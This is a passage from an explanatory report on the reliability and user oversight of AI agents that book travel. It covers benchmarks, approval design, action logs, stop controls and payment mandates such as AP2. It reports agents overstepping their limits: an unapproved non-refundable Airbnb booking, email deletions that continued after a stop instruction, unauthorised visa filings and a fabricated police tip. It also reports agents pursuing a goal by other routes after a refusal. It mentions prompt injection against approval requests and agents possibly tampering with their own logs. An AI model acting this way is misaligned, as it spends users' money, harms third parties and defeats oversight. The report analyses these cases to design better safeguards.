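Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task and found that over two years of releases, accuracy had improved greatly but reliability only slightly. Most models handled simulated technical faults well, but surprisingly, they had more trouble when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation, though the newest models committed far fewer violations overall.

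The group's leaderboard, Princeton's *Benchmark*, shows roughly how far pass^k falls below the average success rate. In March 2026 the top system on the 26 sound airline tasks succeeded in 83.1% of attempts, with a consistency score of 0.77. That score appears to mean that all five attempts had the same result on 20 of the 26 tasks. If so, the system solved between 17 and 20 tasks in all five attempts, a pass^5 of 65% to 77%. A far weaker system, which succeeded in 32.1% of attempts, scored 0.69 for consistency because it mostly failed the same tasks each time.

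### Planning a whole trip

A typical airline task changes one customer's booking, but Maya needs a day, a flight and a room that fit together. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of planning with 1,225 requests for trips of three to seven days. The model searches a fixed set of travel data and writes an itinerary. A program then checks eight common-sense requirements, such as whether the traveller has somewhere to sleep and whether each flight exists in the data. It also checks the traveller's own requests, such as a budget, a type of room or no flying.

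A plan passes only if it meets every requirement. In 2024, GPT-4 produced a passing plan 0.6% of the time, and the other models never did. The rule is harsh but fair, because an itinerary that meets every requirement except the budget is still one Maya can't afford. Much of the difficulty was avoidable. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TREK* that systems that hand the constraints to a conventional solver, a program that finds combinations satisfying fixed rules, have since scored far higher.

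Qi and colleagues tested 15 models on a harder set of 800 requests, of which 533 had a solution. The best model, GPT-5.6, produced a fully workable plan for 46.2% of the solvable requests, and the median model did so for 6.6%. GPT-5.6 did well on almost everything a request made explicit and failed mainly on needs the traveller hadn't stated. It met those needs in 46.3% of the tasks that included any, and scored at least 86.7% on every other check.

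These unstated needs come from a fixed list. If a request mentions an elderly traveller, for example, the program checks the hotel for particular facilities. A real traveller might not care about some of them, but the model could not ask because it had to return either a plan or a refusal. The 46.2% therefore probably understates what an assistant could do for someone who answers its questions.

But models are also poor at judging when to ask. *Trip+* (2026), which tests planning over a longer conversation, found that they made mistakes in deciding whether to plan, ask for clarification or report that a trip was impossible. They also often lost track of needs the traveller had mentioned earlier, so a model could forget Maya's £600 limit when the errand stretches over two days. Older models had trouble with budgets even without the delay. In *TravelEval* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept only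 31.1% of its plans within budget.

Scheduling alone looks easier, since the models in Zou and colleagues' calendar test arranged most of their meetings. The researchers generated each scenario with a known solution, so the missed meetings weren't simply the result of impossible calendars.

### Ten steps at 95%

Maya's errand has about ten steps, counting the searches, messages and payments separately. If each independently succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that all ten succeed is

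$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

A success rate that sounds excellent for one step would therefore spoil four trips in ten. Checking can recover much of the loss. Suppose software notices 80% of failed steps and the assistant tries each of those once more, again with a 95% chance of success. Each step now succeeds with probability

$$0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.988,$$

and all ten succeed about 89% of the time.

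This works only for steps the assistant can repeat. It can run a search again, but it can't undo payment for a non-refundable fare, so the most valuable check comes just before paying. The check also shouldn't rely on the reasoning that caused the error. A few lines of code can detect that £620 exceeds £600, whereas asking the same model whether its plan is right may only repeat the original misunderstanding. Meta acknowledges errors in multi-step reasoning in its newer Muse Wonder models and recommends that a person confirm irreversible actions, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*.

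Real steps aren't independent. If the assistant misreads the day Priya chose, it can carry out every later step perfectly and still ruin the trip. But if failures cluster on a few difficult trips, more than 60% of trips will go well. The calculation illustrates the risk of long errands, but it isn't a forecast for any particular assistant.

### One flight search, three tools

In November 2026, a writer for the travel magazine Afar asked Google's Gemini agent to find a nonstop flight from the Washington area to Cancún, specifying dates and baggage rules. The writer then tried Google's AI Mode (a conversational search tool that can't book) and Muse.

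| Tool | Time | Fare | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's agent | 21 minutes | $767 | At the passenger details, then again before buying |
| AI Mode | Under 10 seconds | $629 | At a link for the writer to book |
| Muse | 3 minutes | $629 | Before booking, to ask for passport, contact and frequent-flyer details |

Gemini clicked slowly through dozens of screens and found the most expensive fare. The search tool, which can't act, was the fastest. Both assistants stopped before spending money, as Maya would want, but this also limits what they can do unattended.

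The trial covered only one search per tool, and fares can change between searches. The price comparison may also be unfair, because the writer had asked Gemini for a nonstop flight, while one of the options Muse described saved money with a tight layover. Nobody completed a purchase, so the trial can't show how often these assistants enter the wrong date or name.

### Muse's unexplained messages

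In the investigation that reproduced Muse's access to Signal messages, Reuters also reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted behaviour by Muse, according to The Straits Times. Some Meta employees had received messages about a childcare request they hadn't made, or products they hadn't ordered. One man, whose Muse normally sent him tides and weather for fishing, received one of these updates with two bank balances added. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared the balances belonged to someone else.

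Other failures cost money. Muse made up prices for things employees were buying, and one employee reported that it had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission.

A Meta spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, said that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, or information the model had made up, and that Meta had already dealt with them. Reuters couldn't establish whether the balances were invented or real. The two explanations call for different fixes, because making the model stick more closely to its sources would reduce invented balances but wouldn't stop Muse from sending one customer's real finances to another. The employee couldn't tell from the message which had happened, but Meta could check whether the figures appeared in the text that the platform gave the model before it wrote.

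Even if Meta is right about the balances, hallucination doesn't explain the Airbnb booking. If the employee's account is correct, the booking was overreach, and it should have been impossible on a platform that asks for approval before every purchase. Either the check failed or Muse treated something the employee had said or set earlier as approval.

A user of the assistant Instinct reportedly had an experience similar to that of the Meta employees when it told him about a document he had never sent. He could tell this was false. Maya also knows which documents she has sent, but she doesn't know the hotel's cancellation terms, so an invented rule about refunds could mislead her until she tries to cancel.

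None of these reports gives a failure rate. Two dozen incidents could be a tiny fraction of Muse's work, since it has had more than 10 million downloads and about a quarter of the people who set up accounts return each day. But many of the posts came from a group where employees report problems, nobody has published how many tasks those employees gave Muse, and some users never notice a mistake. The reports can't be used to compare Muse with Instinct either, because they have different numbers of users and have received very different amounts of press coverage. The reports are still good evidence that such failures also happen outside laboratories.

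### Overreach

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes overreach as a problem of authorisation rather than capability. The assistant finishes the job but also takes steps the user never approved, even if they seem reasonable for the goal. Users rarely list everything that is off limits, so the assistant has to infer where the job ends. Instinct's reported use of emailed codes to complete sign-ups raises the same problem, as does OpenClaw's deletion of a user's emails after she had told it to confirm first.

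An assistant can also overreach just by reading data. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had participants supervise an assistant through a simulated day that included an airport trip. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary and seven went too far. For example, it phoned the airport unasked and read the user's bank activity to help with the travel budget. Maya would see an unwanted call in her phone records, but she might never learn that the assistant had read her bank statements.

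Some extra steps are harmless, and an assistant that asked about every one would be tiresome. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) sets out a sensible way to judge them. Asking first counts in the assistant's favour. So does disclosing the extra step and explaining how to undo it, but only if the step can be undone. By this standard, Maya's assistant could add the train to the airport to her calendar and tell her afterwards, but it would have to ask before buying a non-refundable transfer.

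Assistants can overreach much less often when they are told the limits of a job. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarises a test of four coding products in 500 harmless scenarios. Claude Code took unrequested actions in 0.0% of runs when the instructions spelled out what it was authorised to do, and in 17.1% when they did not. Maya might therefore get better results by writing "book only the flight and the hotel". The result also suggests that a perfect score on a test with clearly stated limits is weak evidence of how an assistant will handle ordinary requests, which seldom state them.

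Developers have seen more serious cases in their own tests. According to Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, Anthropic reported that assistants it was testing took unauthorised actions on federal, state and local government websites to fill out visa applications. The assistants also sent the Philadelphia police a fabricated tip about an unsolved homicide without authorisation.

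In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' summary of a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release the model, so it evidently considered the problem serious.

### From tests to Maya's assistant

The developers' cases don't show that Muse or a dot will file visa applications without approval. GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests so badly that its developer never released it to customers, so it is a poor sample of the models people use. Consumer platforms also add controls around the model, such as an outgoing gate that could block an unapproved form. The coding results come from a different setting, where assistants often have free use of a whole computer.

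Other differences suggest ordinary use could be harder than the tests. The airline in τ-bench gives the model a well-defined set of tools and its complete rules, while Maya's assistant has to use unfamiliar websites written to sell things. Simulated customers have a definite goal that leads to one right answer, but Maya may not have decided how much a shorter walk to the meeting is worth, and she may change her mind after the assistant has paid. A test can also reset its database after every attempt, while a real booking may be hard to undo.

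Findings about the kinds of mistakes models make therefore carry over best. Wrong amounts, forgotten requirements and unrequested extras occur in several settings and with models from different companies, so a platform should guard against all three. The percentages carry over much less well, because the same model can do better or worse with a different harness, language or set of tools.

The same error rate matters more when an assistant acts on its own results than when a person checks them first. Rabanser and colleagues note that a system that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it works alone. With a 10% error rate, Maya would need to spend a few minutes checking the flights her assistant suggests, but if it books them overnight, one trip in ten could have a ticket for the wrong day.

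## User oversight: approvals, records and stopping

To supervise her assistant, Maya needs to be able to understand what it is about to do, refuse, find out afterwards what it did, and stop or undo it. She can have some of these abilities without the others. An approval button lets her refuse a "hotel booking", but if the request doesn't show the dates, she can't tell whether they are right. A full history the next morning would show her what went wrong, but she may already have lost the fare.

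Supervision also starts before the assistant acts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding assistants. The developers set limits in advance, planned with the assistant, watched it work and reviewed the results.

### Approving a plan, a step or a rule

Maya could approve the whole plan at once: flights out on Tuesday and back on Thursday, two nights at a specific hotel, and a total price of £540. Seeing the flights and hotel together gives her the best chance to notice if their dates don't match. But prices and availability can change before the assistant pays.

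If she approves each step instead, she sees the final price and terms just before each payment, but only for one purchase at a time. She could approve a hotel stay from Wednesday to Friday without noticing that her flight home is on Thursday.

A standing rule decides a whole class of actions in advance, such as always allowing new entries in a user's travel calendar or never allowing the assistant to delete email. It applies even while the user is asleep, but she has to write it without knowing which cases will come up. Anthropic lets users of its Claude assistant set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". A user could let Claude read her calendar freely, for example, but require approval before it sends an invitation, leaving her to decide on each invitation when it comes up.

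### What the platforms ask about

| Platform | When it asks | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| Muse | Before every purchase, and before sensitive actions such as sending email | Can let it take steps other than purchases without asking, for a chosen time |
| Gemini Spark | Before certain sensitive actions, such as emails and purchases | Which apps it can use |
| OpenAI's dots | Before actions that the user's rules reserve for approval | Which actions a dot takes alone, asks about or can't take |
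| OpenClaw | Before high-risk commands, if the owner's settings require it | Almost everything, including how often it asks |

Muse has the clearest fixed rule, since Meta requires approval for every purchase. If the employee's report of an unapproved Airbnb booking is correct, the rule has failed at least once. Shivam notes that these companies still find it difficult to decide which actions need approval.

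The wording of an approval request matters as much as its timing. In the earlier example, the assistant planned for 9 March but typed 09/03 into a form that puts the month first. If the model wrote the approval request, Maya would read "9 March" and agree. A request that software built from the submitted form would show her 3 September instead.

An attacker who had taken over the model could also describe a payment to a stranger as a hotel deposit, or claim that Maya had already agreed. The platform can prevent a false claim of consent by passing the approval request and her answer directly between her and the outgoing gate. David Singleton of Meta says Muse's requests go straight to the user without passing through the model, to protect against prompt injection. Meta also says Muse shows users exactly what it is about to do. It is unclear from these statements whether the model writes the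 description, and a request sent straight to the user could still contain the model's wording.

An approval request can also describe an action exactly without helping the user judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with assistants' use of files and found that 31 involved approval requests that didn't tell users what they needed to know. The requests showed a command but not its effect on the files, and a short command can run a long script that the user never sees.

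Bookings are easier to describe. If software gets the seller, dates, price and cancellation terms through a connector, it can put them into a template. In a browser, the action may be a click on a button marked "Confirm", and the platform has to work out from the page what that click will buy. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, suggests also showing whether the user can recover from the action. For Maya, this could be a line saying she can cancel the room until 7 March but can't get a refund on the fare.

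### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading approval requests when there are too many. Suppose Maya's trip involves 30 actions, counting every search, page and form. She can't undo three of them: the email to Priya, the payment for a non-refundable flight and the message confirming the meeting. If each action has a 2% chance of being wrong, the expected number of irreversible errors is 3 × 0.02, or 0.06 per trip.

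Suppose Maya catches 90% of errors when the platform asks only about those three actions, but 50% when it asks about all 30. The expected numbers of irreversible errors she misses are then

$$3 \times 0.02 \times 0.10 = 0.006 \quad\text{and}\quad 3 \times 0.02 \times 0.50 = 0.03.$$

Asking about everything therefore lets through five times as many irreversible errors. But it also lets Maya check the other 27 actions, which contain an average of 0.54 errors per trip. With 30 requests, she would catch half of these, or 0.27. The extra requests prevent 0.27 reversible errors per trip and let through 0.024 more irreversible ones. Even ignoring Maya's time, they are worthwhile only if an irreversible error is less than about 11 times as bad as a reversible one. Losing a £230 fare is far more than 11 times as bad as deleting a duplicate calendar entry.

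The catch rates are invented, but users do experience approval fatigue. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time. A history of approvals may therefore reflect habit or haste, so a platform shouldn't treat it as proof that the user wants fewer checks. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involved automatic approval. Some users had chosen it to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session.

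### When people take part in everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether an assistant gets better results when people take part in its work. The 248 participants used a simulated assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, for six everyday tasks, including paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair. The assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, approve or correct each step, do both, or do neither.

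Most participants who could intervene did so. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could correct steps did so at least once. But neither kind of involvement reliably improved results overall. The assistant completed 54% of tasks correctly without help and 56% when people could edit both the plan and the steps. The averages hide large differences between tasks:

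| Task | No involvement | Plan only | Steps only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Setting alarms | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Booking a London–Amsterdam return flight | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Planning a week in Japan | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

The currency plan combined two transactions into one step, and the assistant carried out only one of them, so people had to edit the plan to fix it. The Japan plan was sound, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people could correct this only during execution. The alarm plan was already correct, and editing it made the results worse. The differences for the flight were too small to be reliable.

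On the three tasks with flawed plans, only 3% to 27% of participants, depending on the task and group, correctly judged that they shouldn't trust the plan. Being able to edit the plan didn't reliably improve their judgement. People who took part in both planning and execution reported a heavier mental load.

GPT-3.5-turbo was an old model by 2025, and newer assistants should make fewer mistakes. Some of the damage from editing may have come from the plan editor's unfamiliar format, which required exactly one action in each main step. But Maya could still approve a plausible plan with the wrong hotel nights.

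### Standing rules that postpone the decision

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan tested whether rules written in advance protect people better than case-by-case approval. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an AI agent through a simulated day that included seven unrequested actions.

| | User approves every action | Model decides which actions need approval | User writes rules in advance |
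|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average approval requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average supervision time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. Each person had chosen "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among people who were asked about every action.

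Some of these approvals may have been sensible. For example, most people in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight. But even excluding the phone call, the approval rates were 61% and 32%.

Approval fatigue doesn't explain the difference, because the people with their own rules received fewer requests and approved more of them. They may have felt that choosing "ask" had already protected them, but Yan acknowledges that the experiment can't show why. The experiment doesn't support the assumption that people check more carefully when asked less often, though sessions with about two minutes of decisions are a poor test of fatigue.

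Every private-data action in the simulation was unrequested, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked only actions that participants hadn't asked for. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose that rule, presumably because they couldn't know this in advance. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, including those with the weakest protection.

No real money or data was at stake. Yan added some participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but the initial sample gave a similar result. After correction for multiple comparisons, the rules group still differed reliably from the group that approved everything, but not from the group with model review.

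### What carries over from programming

Much of the other research on supervision concerns programmers. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an assistant whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes subtly flawed. In a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, participants could describe having checked less carefully but might not notice it at the time.

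*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same programming experiment. People missed hidden faults but were still confident, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. Maya would make the same mistake if she checked that a confirmation email had arrived but not that the hotel dates matched her flights.

The paper also reports on two systems whose accuracy without supervision differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same 76% reliability target. Maya therefore can't tell from an assistant's advertised success rate how much checking it needs.

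Some of this evidence may not apply to travel. Programmers can face hundreds of approval requests in one session, while Maya would get about four from Muse, so she is less likely to tire of them. Her decisions are probably also easier to get right, because dates and prices are easier to judge than commands. But her mistakes are probably harder to correct. Programmers can run tests and usually restore an earlier version of their work, while Maya can't test a hotel stay or restore a lost fare.

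### What the action record should contain

If Maya ends up with a ticket for the wrong day, she could ask the assistant what happened. Meta suggests that users ask Muse what it is doing and what it can access. But the model generates its answer from the text it has been given, which may not include the session in which it bought the ticket. A plausible answer is therefore weak evidence of what happened, as with Muse's account of the keyboard sale.

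An action record is more reliable because the platform writes it as the action happens, from what the assistant sent and what the service returned. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examined what OpenClaw leaves on a computer by comparing copies of the disk from before and after each action. OpenClaw saves every tool request with an identifier and the exact details the model supplied. It saves the result under the same identifier, with the time and whether there was an error. An investigator could therefore see that an airline had rejected a payment even if the model told Maya the payment had gone through.

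The same files can contain text that appears to give the model's reasoning. This text can be a clue to why the assistant chose the wrong day, but it isn't proof. The companies behind leading models mostly provide only summaries of the reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert also cite research in which the reasoning models gave often left out information that had influenced their answers.

OpenClaw's records also have gaps. It deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours, although the conversation files last longer. It doesn't permanently store the exact text that the model received for each decision, so an investigator may be unable to tell whether that text included Maya's budget. The files are on the machine where the assistant works, so an assistant with broad access could change them. Gruber and Hilgert advise that a tool request that appears in the logs but not in the conversation file may indicate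 tampering. A platform can reduce the risk of tampering by keeping a copy of the records that the assistant can't edit.

For the flight, a useful entry would look something like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Monday 1 March, 09:14 |
| Action | Paid the airline £230: London to Lisbon on 9 March, returning on 11 March |
| Authority | Maya's approval at 09:13, with the wording she saw |
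| Airline's response | Payment accepted; booking reference issued |
| Running total | £230 of £600 |
| Can she undo it? | No refund |

The wording matters if Maya later says she approved a different date. Meta says Muse's record includes every permission the user has approved. That should also help Maya distinguish a decision she made that morning from a standing permission she has forgotten. A complete record can still be too long to use. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) treats locating and defining errors as a separate part of supervision. Maya would find a mistake faster if the platform showed payments and messages first and kept the dozens of searches on a separate page.

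### Summer Yue's inbox

OpenClaw deleted messages from Meta researcher Summer Yue's inbox although she had told it to confirm first, and it continued after she told it to stop. Axios instead reports that the assistant deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email. The difference affects what she could recover, because email services usually keep deleted messages in a bin for a while, but a command can delete a file immediately.

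Evidently, nothing outside the model enforced her instruction to confirm. OpenClaw shortens long conversations by replacing earlier parts with a summary, a process called compaction. A large inbox can quickly fill a conversation, so a likely explanation is that compaction removed or weakened her instruction and the model continued the clean-up without confirming.

Her messages telling it to stop could also work only if the model received and followed them. According to Gruber and Hilgert, an OpenClaw session can queue messages sent while the assistant is busy, so the model may not receive them until later. Even if a message arrives promptly, the model may respond incorrectly, or may have already issued a command that deletes hundreds of messages at once. Any of these would explain why the deletions continued, but it isn't clear which one happened.

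A stop control outside the model wouldn't depend on any of this. When Yue pressed it, the harness would reject further tool requests and end any running commands, whatever the model returned next. It would have to work from her phone as well as from the computer running OpenClaw. But it wouldn't restore deleted messages. A harness that refused to delete anything without her approval would have helped her more, because it would have prevented the first deletion.

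### Stopping everything, and undoing what is left

A stop control has to cover more than the current conversation. OpenClaw can run scheduled tasks in separate sessions and assign work to temporary assistants that have their own sessions. If Maya stopped only the conversation about Lisbon, a scheduled task might still start a new search the next morning.

| What Maya does | What it stops | What may continue |
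|---|---|---|
| Stops the current task | Its remaining steps | Timers and other tasks |
| Blocks all outgoing actions | New messages, bookings and payments | Work inside the platform |
| Revokes Google access | New requests to her mail and calendar | Browser sessions; use of data already copied |
| Cancels with the hotel | The stay, if the terms allow it | Other people's plans based on it |

*Let the Agent Do It?* reports that assistants look for alternatives after a user refuses an approval request, so a refusal may not stop them from pursuing the same goal. Looking for alternatives is useful when Maya rejects a hotel and wants another one. But if she refuses to let the assistant email Priya's manager, she doesn't want it to send the same question through the company's website. The platform should let her choose between refusing one attempt and ruling out the goal altogether.

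Users can watch Muse browse the web and can take over at any point, but this helps only while they are watching. Meta also offers a reset that deletes all of a user's Muse data, presumably including the record of Muse's actions. After a bad booking, Maya should therefore save that record before she uses the reset.

Stopping halfway can cause problems too. If Maya stops the assistant after it has paid for the flight but before it has booked a room, she has only the flight. If she stops it while a payment is in progress, neither she nor the platform may know whether the payment succeeded, and she could pay twice by trying again. The platform should show her which actions have finished, which haven't started and which are uncertain.

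Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions. The assistant would go ahead unless the user cancelled, and the user could still undo the action afterwards. Maya could use this for calendar changes without having to approve each one. It would be unsuitable for a non-refundable fare, because her silence might only mean that she was asleep.

### More approvals or tighter limits

Some people want assistants to ask more often, because only the user knows whether a permitted action is the right one. Meta's Rule of Two requires a person's approval or another reliable check when an assistant combines untrusted content, private data and outside actions. The World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* recommends clear rules for when consequential tasks need human approval, along with separating access to critical systems and keeping logs.

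Approvals let users catch mistakes that no rule covers, such as booking a hotel beside a nightclub. But they depend on the user's attention, and people who were asked to approve each action in Yan's experiment still allowed 40% of the unrequested ones. The platform also can't proceed when nobody is available to answer.

Others prefer narrower permissions, which apply whether or not Maya is paying attention. In Yan's study, the few "never" rules automatically blocked 31 unrequested actions, but also 11 that the task required. Even a well-chosen permission can't ensure that the assistant does only what the user wants. An assistant with permission to book one hotel room in Lisbon could still book the wrong one. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described assistants doing more than asked while staying within their permissions.

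Reversible holds give Maya time to correct a mistake. If the assistant holds the wrong room overnight, she can let the hold lapse in the morning. But this only works if the seller offers holds, and sellers have reason to charge for them or stop offering them if assistants routinely hold things they don't buy.

A spending limit caps how much money she can lose, even if every other check fails. But it would allow a bad £540 trip and block a £610 trip that she might gladly accept, and it wouldn't prevent the assistant from telling Jonas about her hospital appointment.

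Maya is best served by limits that let the assistant ask her less often, and only about choices the limits can't settle. Suppose the airline's hold expires at three in the morning, and Priya might not confirm the day until after Maya has gone to bed. Before then, Maya could approve that exact flight for up to £240, provided Priya accepts Wednesday. The permission would end when the hold does. Software outside the model would check the flight, the price and the time. If Priya proposed Thursday instead, the assistant would let the fare go and ask Maya in the morning.

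## Payment and responsibility when a booking goes wrong

Suppose the assistant books Maya's outbound flight for Wednesday 10 March instead of Tuesday the 9th. The airline is right and the price is within her budget, but the fare is non-refundable. Her chance of getting the money back depends partly on how the assistant paid, because payment methods have different checks.

### Stored cards and single-use cards

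The simplest way to pay is with a stored card. The platform enters Maya's card number on the airline's payment page, and the airline's payment processor sends it to her card issuer with the amount. The issuer can check her available credit and look for signs of fraud, but it doesn't know which day she wants to fly. The number works for later purchases too, so a thief who copies it can keep using it until the issuer blocks the card.

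A single-use card number removes most of that second risk. Muse can pay this way through Stripe's Link, but Maya couldn't use the service from London. According to Link's FAQ, its wallet for assistants is open only to people who created their accounts in the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan or Singapore.

Suppose instead that Maya lives in Boston and wants a $700 return flight to Lisbon, leaving on Monday 8 March. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, a guide for developers, describes the steps:

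1. The assistant sends Link a spend request with the amount, the airline's name and web address, and a description of the purchase.
2. Link shows Maya the request, and she approves it with a fingerprint, face scan or passkey.
3. Link reserves $700 on her real card and issues a card number that works once.
4. The assistant enters that number on the airline's payment page.
5. The airline charges the final price. If the price has risen above $700, the assistant must ask Maya to approve the new total.

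Maya has 30 minutes to answer, but by default Stripe's tool stops waiting after ten. If she takes longer than that, the assistant may have given up by the time she approves.

The description must be at least 100 characters long. Because the assistant supplies it, the date Maya reads there may not match the ticket. Link tells customers that they are approving only the proposed amount. They remain responsible for whatever the assistant buys, even if it accidentally buys a different product from the one it showed them.

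### Payment mandates under AP2

A payment mandate can limit more than the amount. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two linked mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the assistant may buy and goes to the seller. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that process the payment.

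If Maya is present, she approves the final purchase herself. If she will be away, she signs "open" mandates that set limits, and the assistant later signs "closed" mandates for a specific purchase. Take the London version of her trip, in which the airline's hold expires at three in the morning and she has allowed up to £240 for the flight. The purchase would go as follows:

1. The assistant drafts the open mandates.
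2. Ordinary software, with no language model in it, shows Maya the limits. She confirms her identity, and the software signs the mandates. They include the assistant's public key, so that only this assistant can use them.
3. During the night, Priya accepts Wednesday. The assistant selects the flight, and the airline returns a signed description of the order.
4. The assistant signs the closed mandates. A hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the airline's description, ties them to that order.
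5. The company that holds Maya's card details checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token. The airline checks the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to the order.

The limits in the two open mandates might look like this, with field names from the current version, 0.2:

| Mandate | Field | Value for Maya's flight |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | checkout.allowed_merchants | The airline |
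| Checkout | checkout.line_items | One London–Lisbon return ticket, economy |
| Payment | payment.allowed_payees | The airline |
| Payment | payment.amount_range | At most 24,000 pence |
| Payment | payment.reference | The hash of the open checkout mandate |
| Both | cnf | The assistant's public key |
| Both | exp | Three in the morning |

These limits would stop some mistakes and miss others:

| Mistake | Result |
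|---|---|
| The fare is £260 | Blocked, because it exceeds the maximum |
| The assistant tries to pay a fake airline site | Blocked, because the seller isn't on the list |
| The assistant pays at four in the morning | Blocked, because the mandates have expired |
| The ticket is for 10 March and costs £230 | Allowed, if the item code covers any date on the route |
| The fare is non-refundable, but Maya wanted a flexible one | Allowed, if both fares share an item code |
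| Priya chose Thursday, but the assistant buys the ticket anyway | Allowed, because no field mentions Priya's answer |

AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes an "execution date", but that is the date of the payment, not the flight. The airline could make the mandate restrict the travel date by giving each flight on each date its own item code. If the mandate listed only the code for the 9 March flight, the airline's software would have to reject an order for the 10th. Developers can also add new kinds of limit, such as a travel date, but the airline's software would have to support them. Neither method helps if the assistant puts the wrong flight in the mandate and Maya signs it without noticing.

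Maya's £600 budget for the whole trip is also awkward to enforce. AP2 has a running budget for repeated payments, but its rules for checking items don't allow one checkout mandate to cover several orders. She would probably need separate mandates of £240 for the flight and £360 for the hotel. If the flight cost £230, the £10 saved wouldn't carry over to the hotel.

A mandate helps only if the seller accepts it. Under UCP, Google's related shopping protocol, the user has to complete the purchase by hand unless the seller supports AP2 mandates, according to *Checkout Capability*. On most airline sites, the assistant will still need a card.

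### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard developed a similar system, Verifiable Intent, with Google. Mastercard's draft, *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), links up to three signed records. The first comes from the company that provides Maya's card credentials and lasts about a year. In the second, Maya sets limits for the assistant. The third, signed by the assistant, records the final purchase and lasts about five minutes. If Maya approves the final purchase herself, the system needs only the first two.

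Under the draft, Maya's limits last 24 hours to 30 days when the assistant buys without her. That suits an assistant watching for a cheaper fare but is longer than she needs for a hold that expires overnight. AP2 recommends the shortest lifetime that lets the assistant finish its task.

Verifiable Intent has much the same gap as AP2. Software enforces the amount, the payee and the merchant, but details such as a product's name, colour or size are included only for information. A travel date would probably also go unenforced unless the item code included it.

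Mastercard's chief digital officer promises a clear audit trail that will help resolve disputes "quickly and fairly" (Fourez, 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*). But dispute resolution is outside the scope of both the draft and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*. Both systems can supply evidence about a mistaken booking, but neither determines who pays for it.

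### Authenticated, authorised and intended

A purchase is authenticated if the evidence shows who made it, authorised if it falls within the permission the user gave, and intended if it is what the user wanted. Visa's protocol for signed web requests helps a seller authenticate an assistant, but a mandate is better evidence of what the user authorised.

| Purchase | Authenticated | Authorised | Intended |
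|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses Maya's stolen card number | No | No | No |
| The assistant buys a shirt it was told only to find | Yes | No | No |
| The assistant buys a £230 ticket for the wrong day | Yes | Disputed | No |
| The assistant buys the right ticket | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes an assistant that buys a shirt despite an instruction not to buy. The shop's records show an order from the customer's account, the payment service's records show the charge, and the assistant's provider has the instruction. All three records can be accurate, but no company has all of them. Luitel proposes giving each task a reference number that appears in every company's records, so that an investigator can match them.

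The wrong-day ticket is harder to classify because Maya gave her permission in two forms. Her message to the assistant specified Tuesday, but the mandate she signed set only a seller, a route and a maximum price. The airline saw only the mandate, so it would reasonably treat the ticket as authorised. Maya would reply that she never authorised a Wednesday flight. Much of the legal argument depends on whether the message or the mandate defines what she authorised.

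### The claim against the airline in the United States

In the Boston example, Maya asked to leave on Monday 8 March. Her assistant instead buys a $700 non-refundable ticket for Wednesday the 10th, by which time the meeting will be over. It buys directly from the airline at 09:14 on Monday 1 March.

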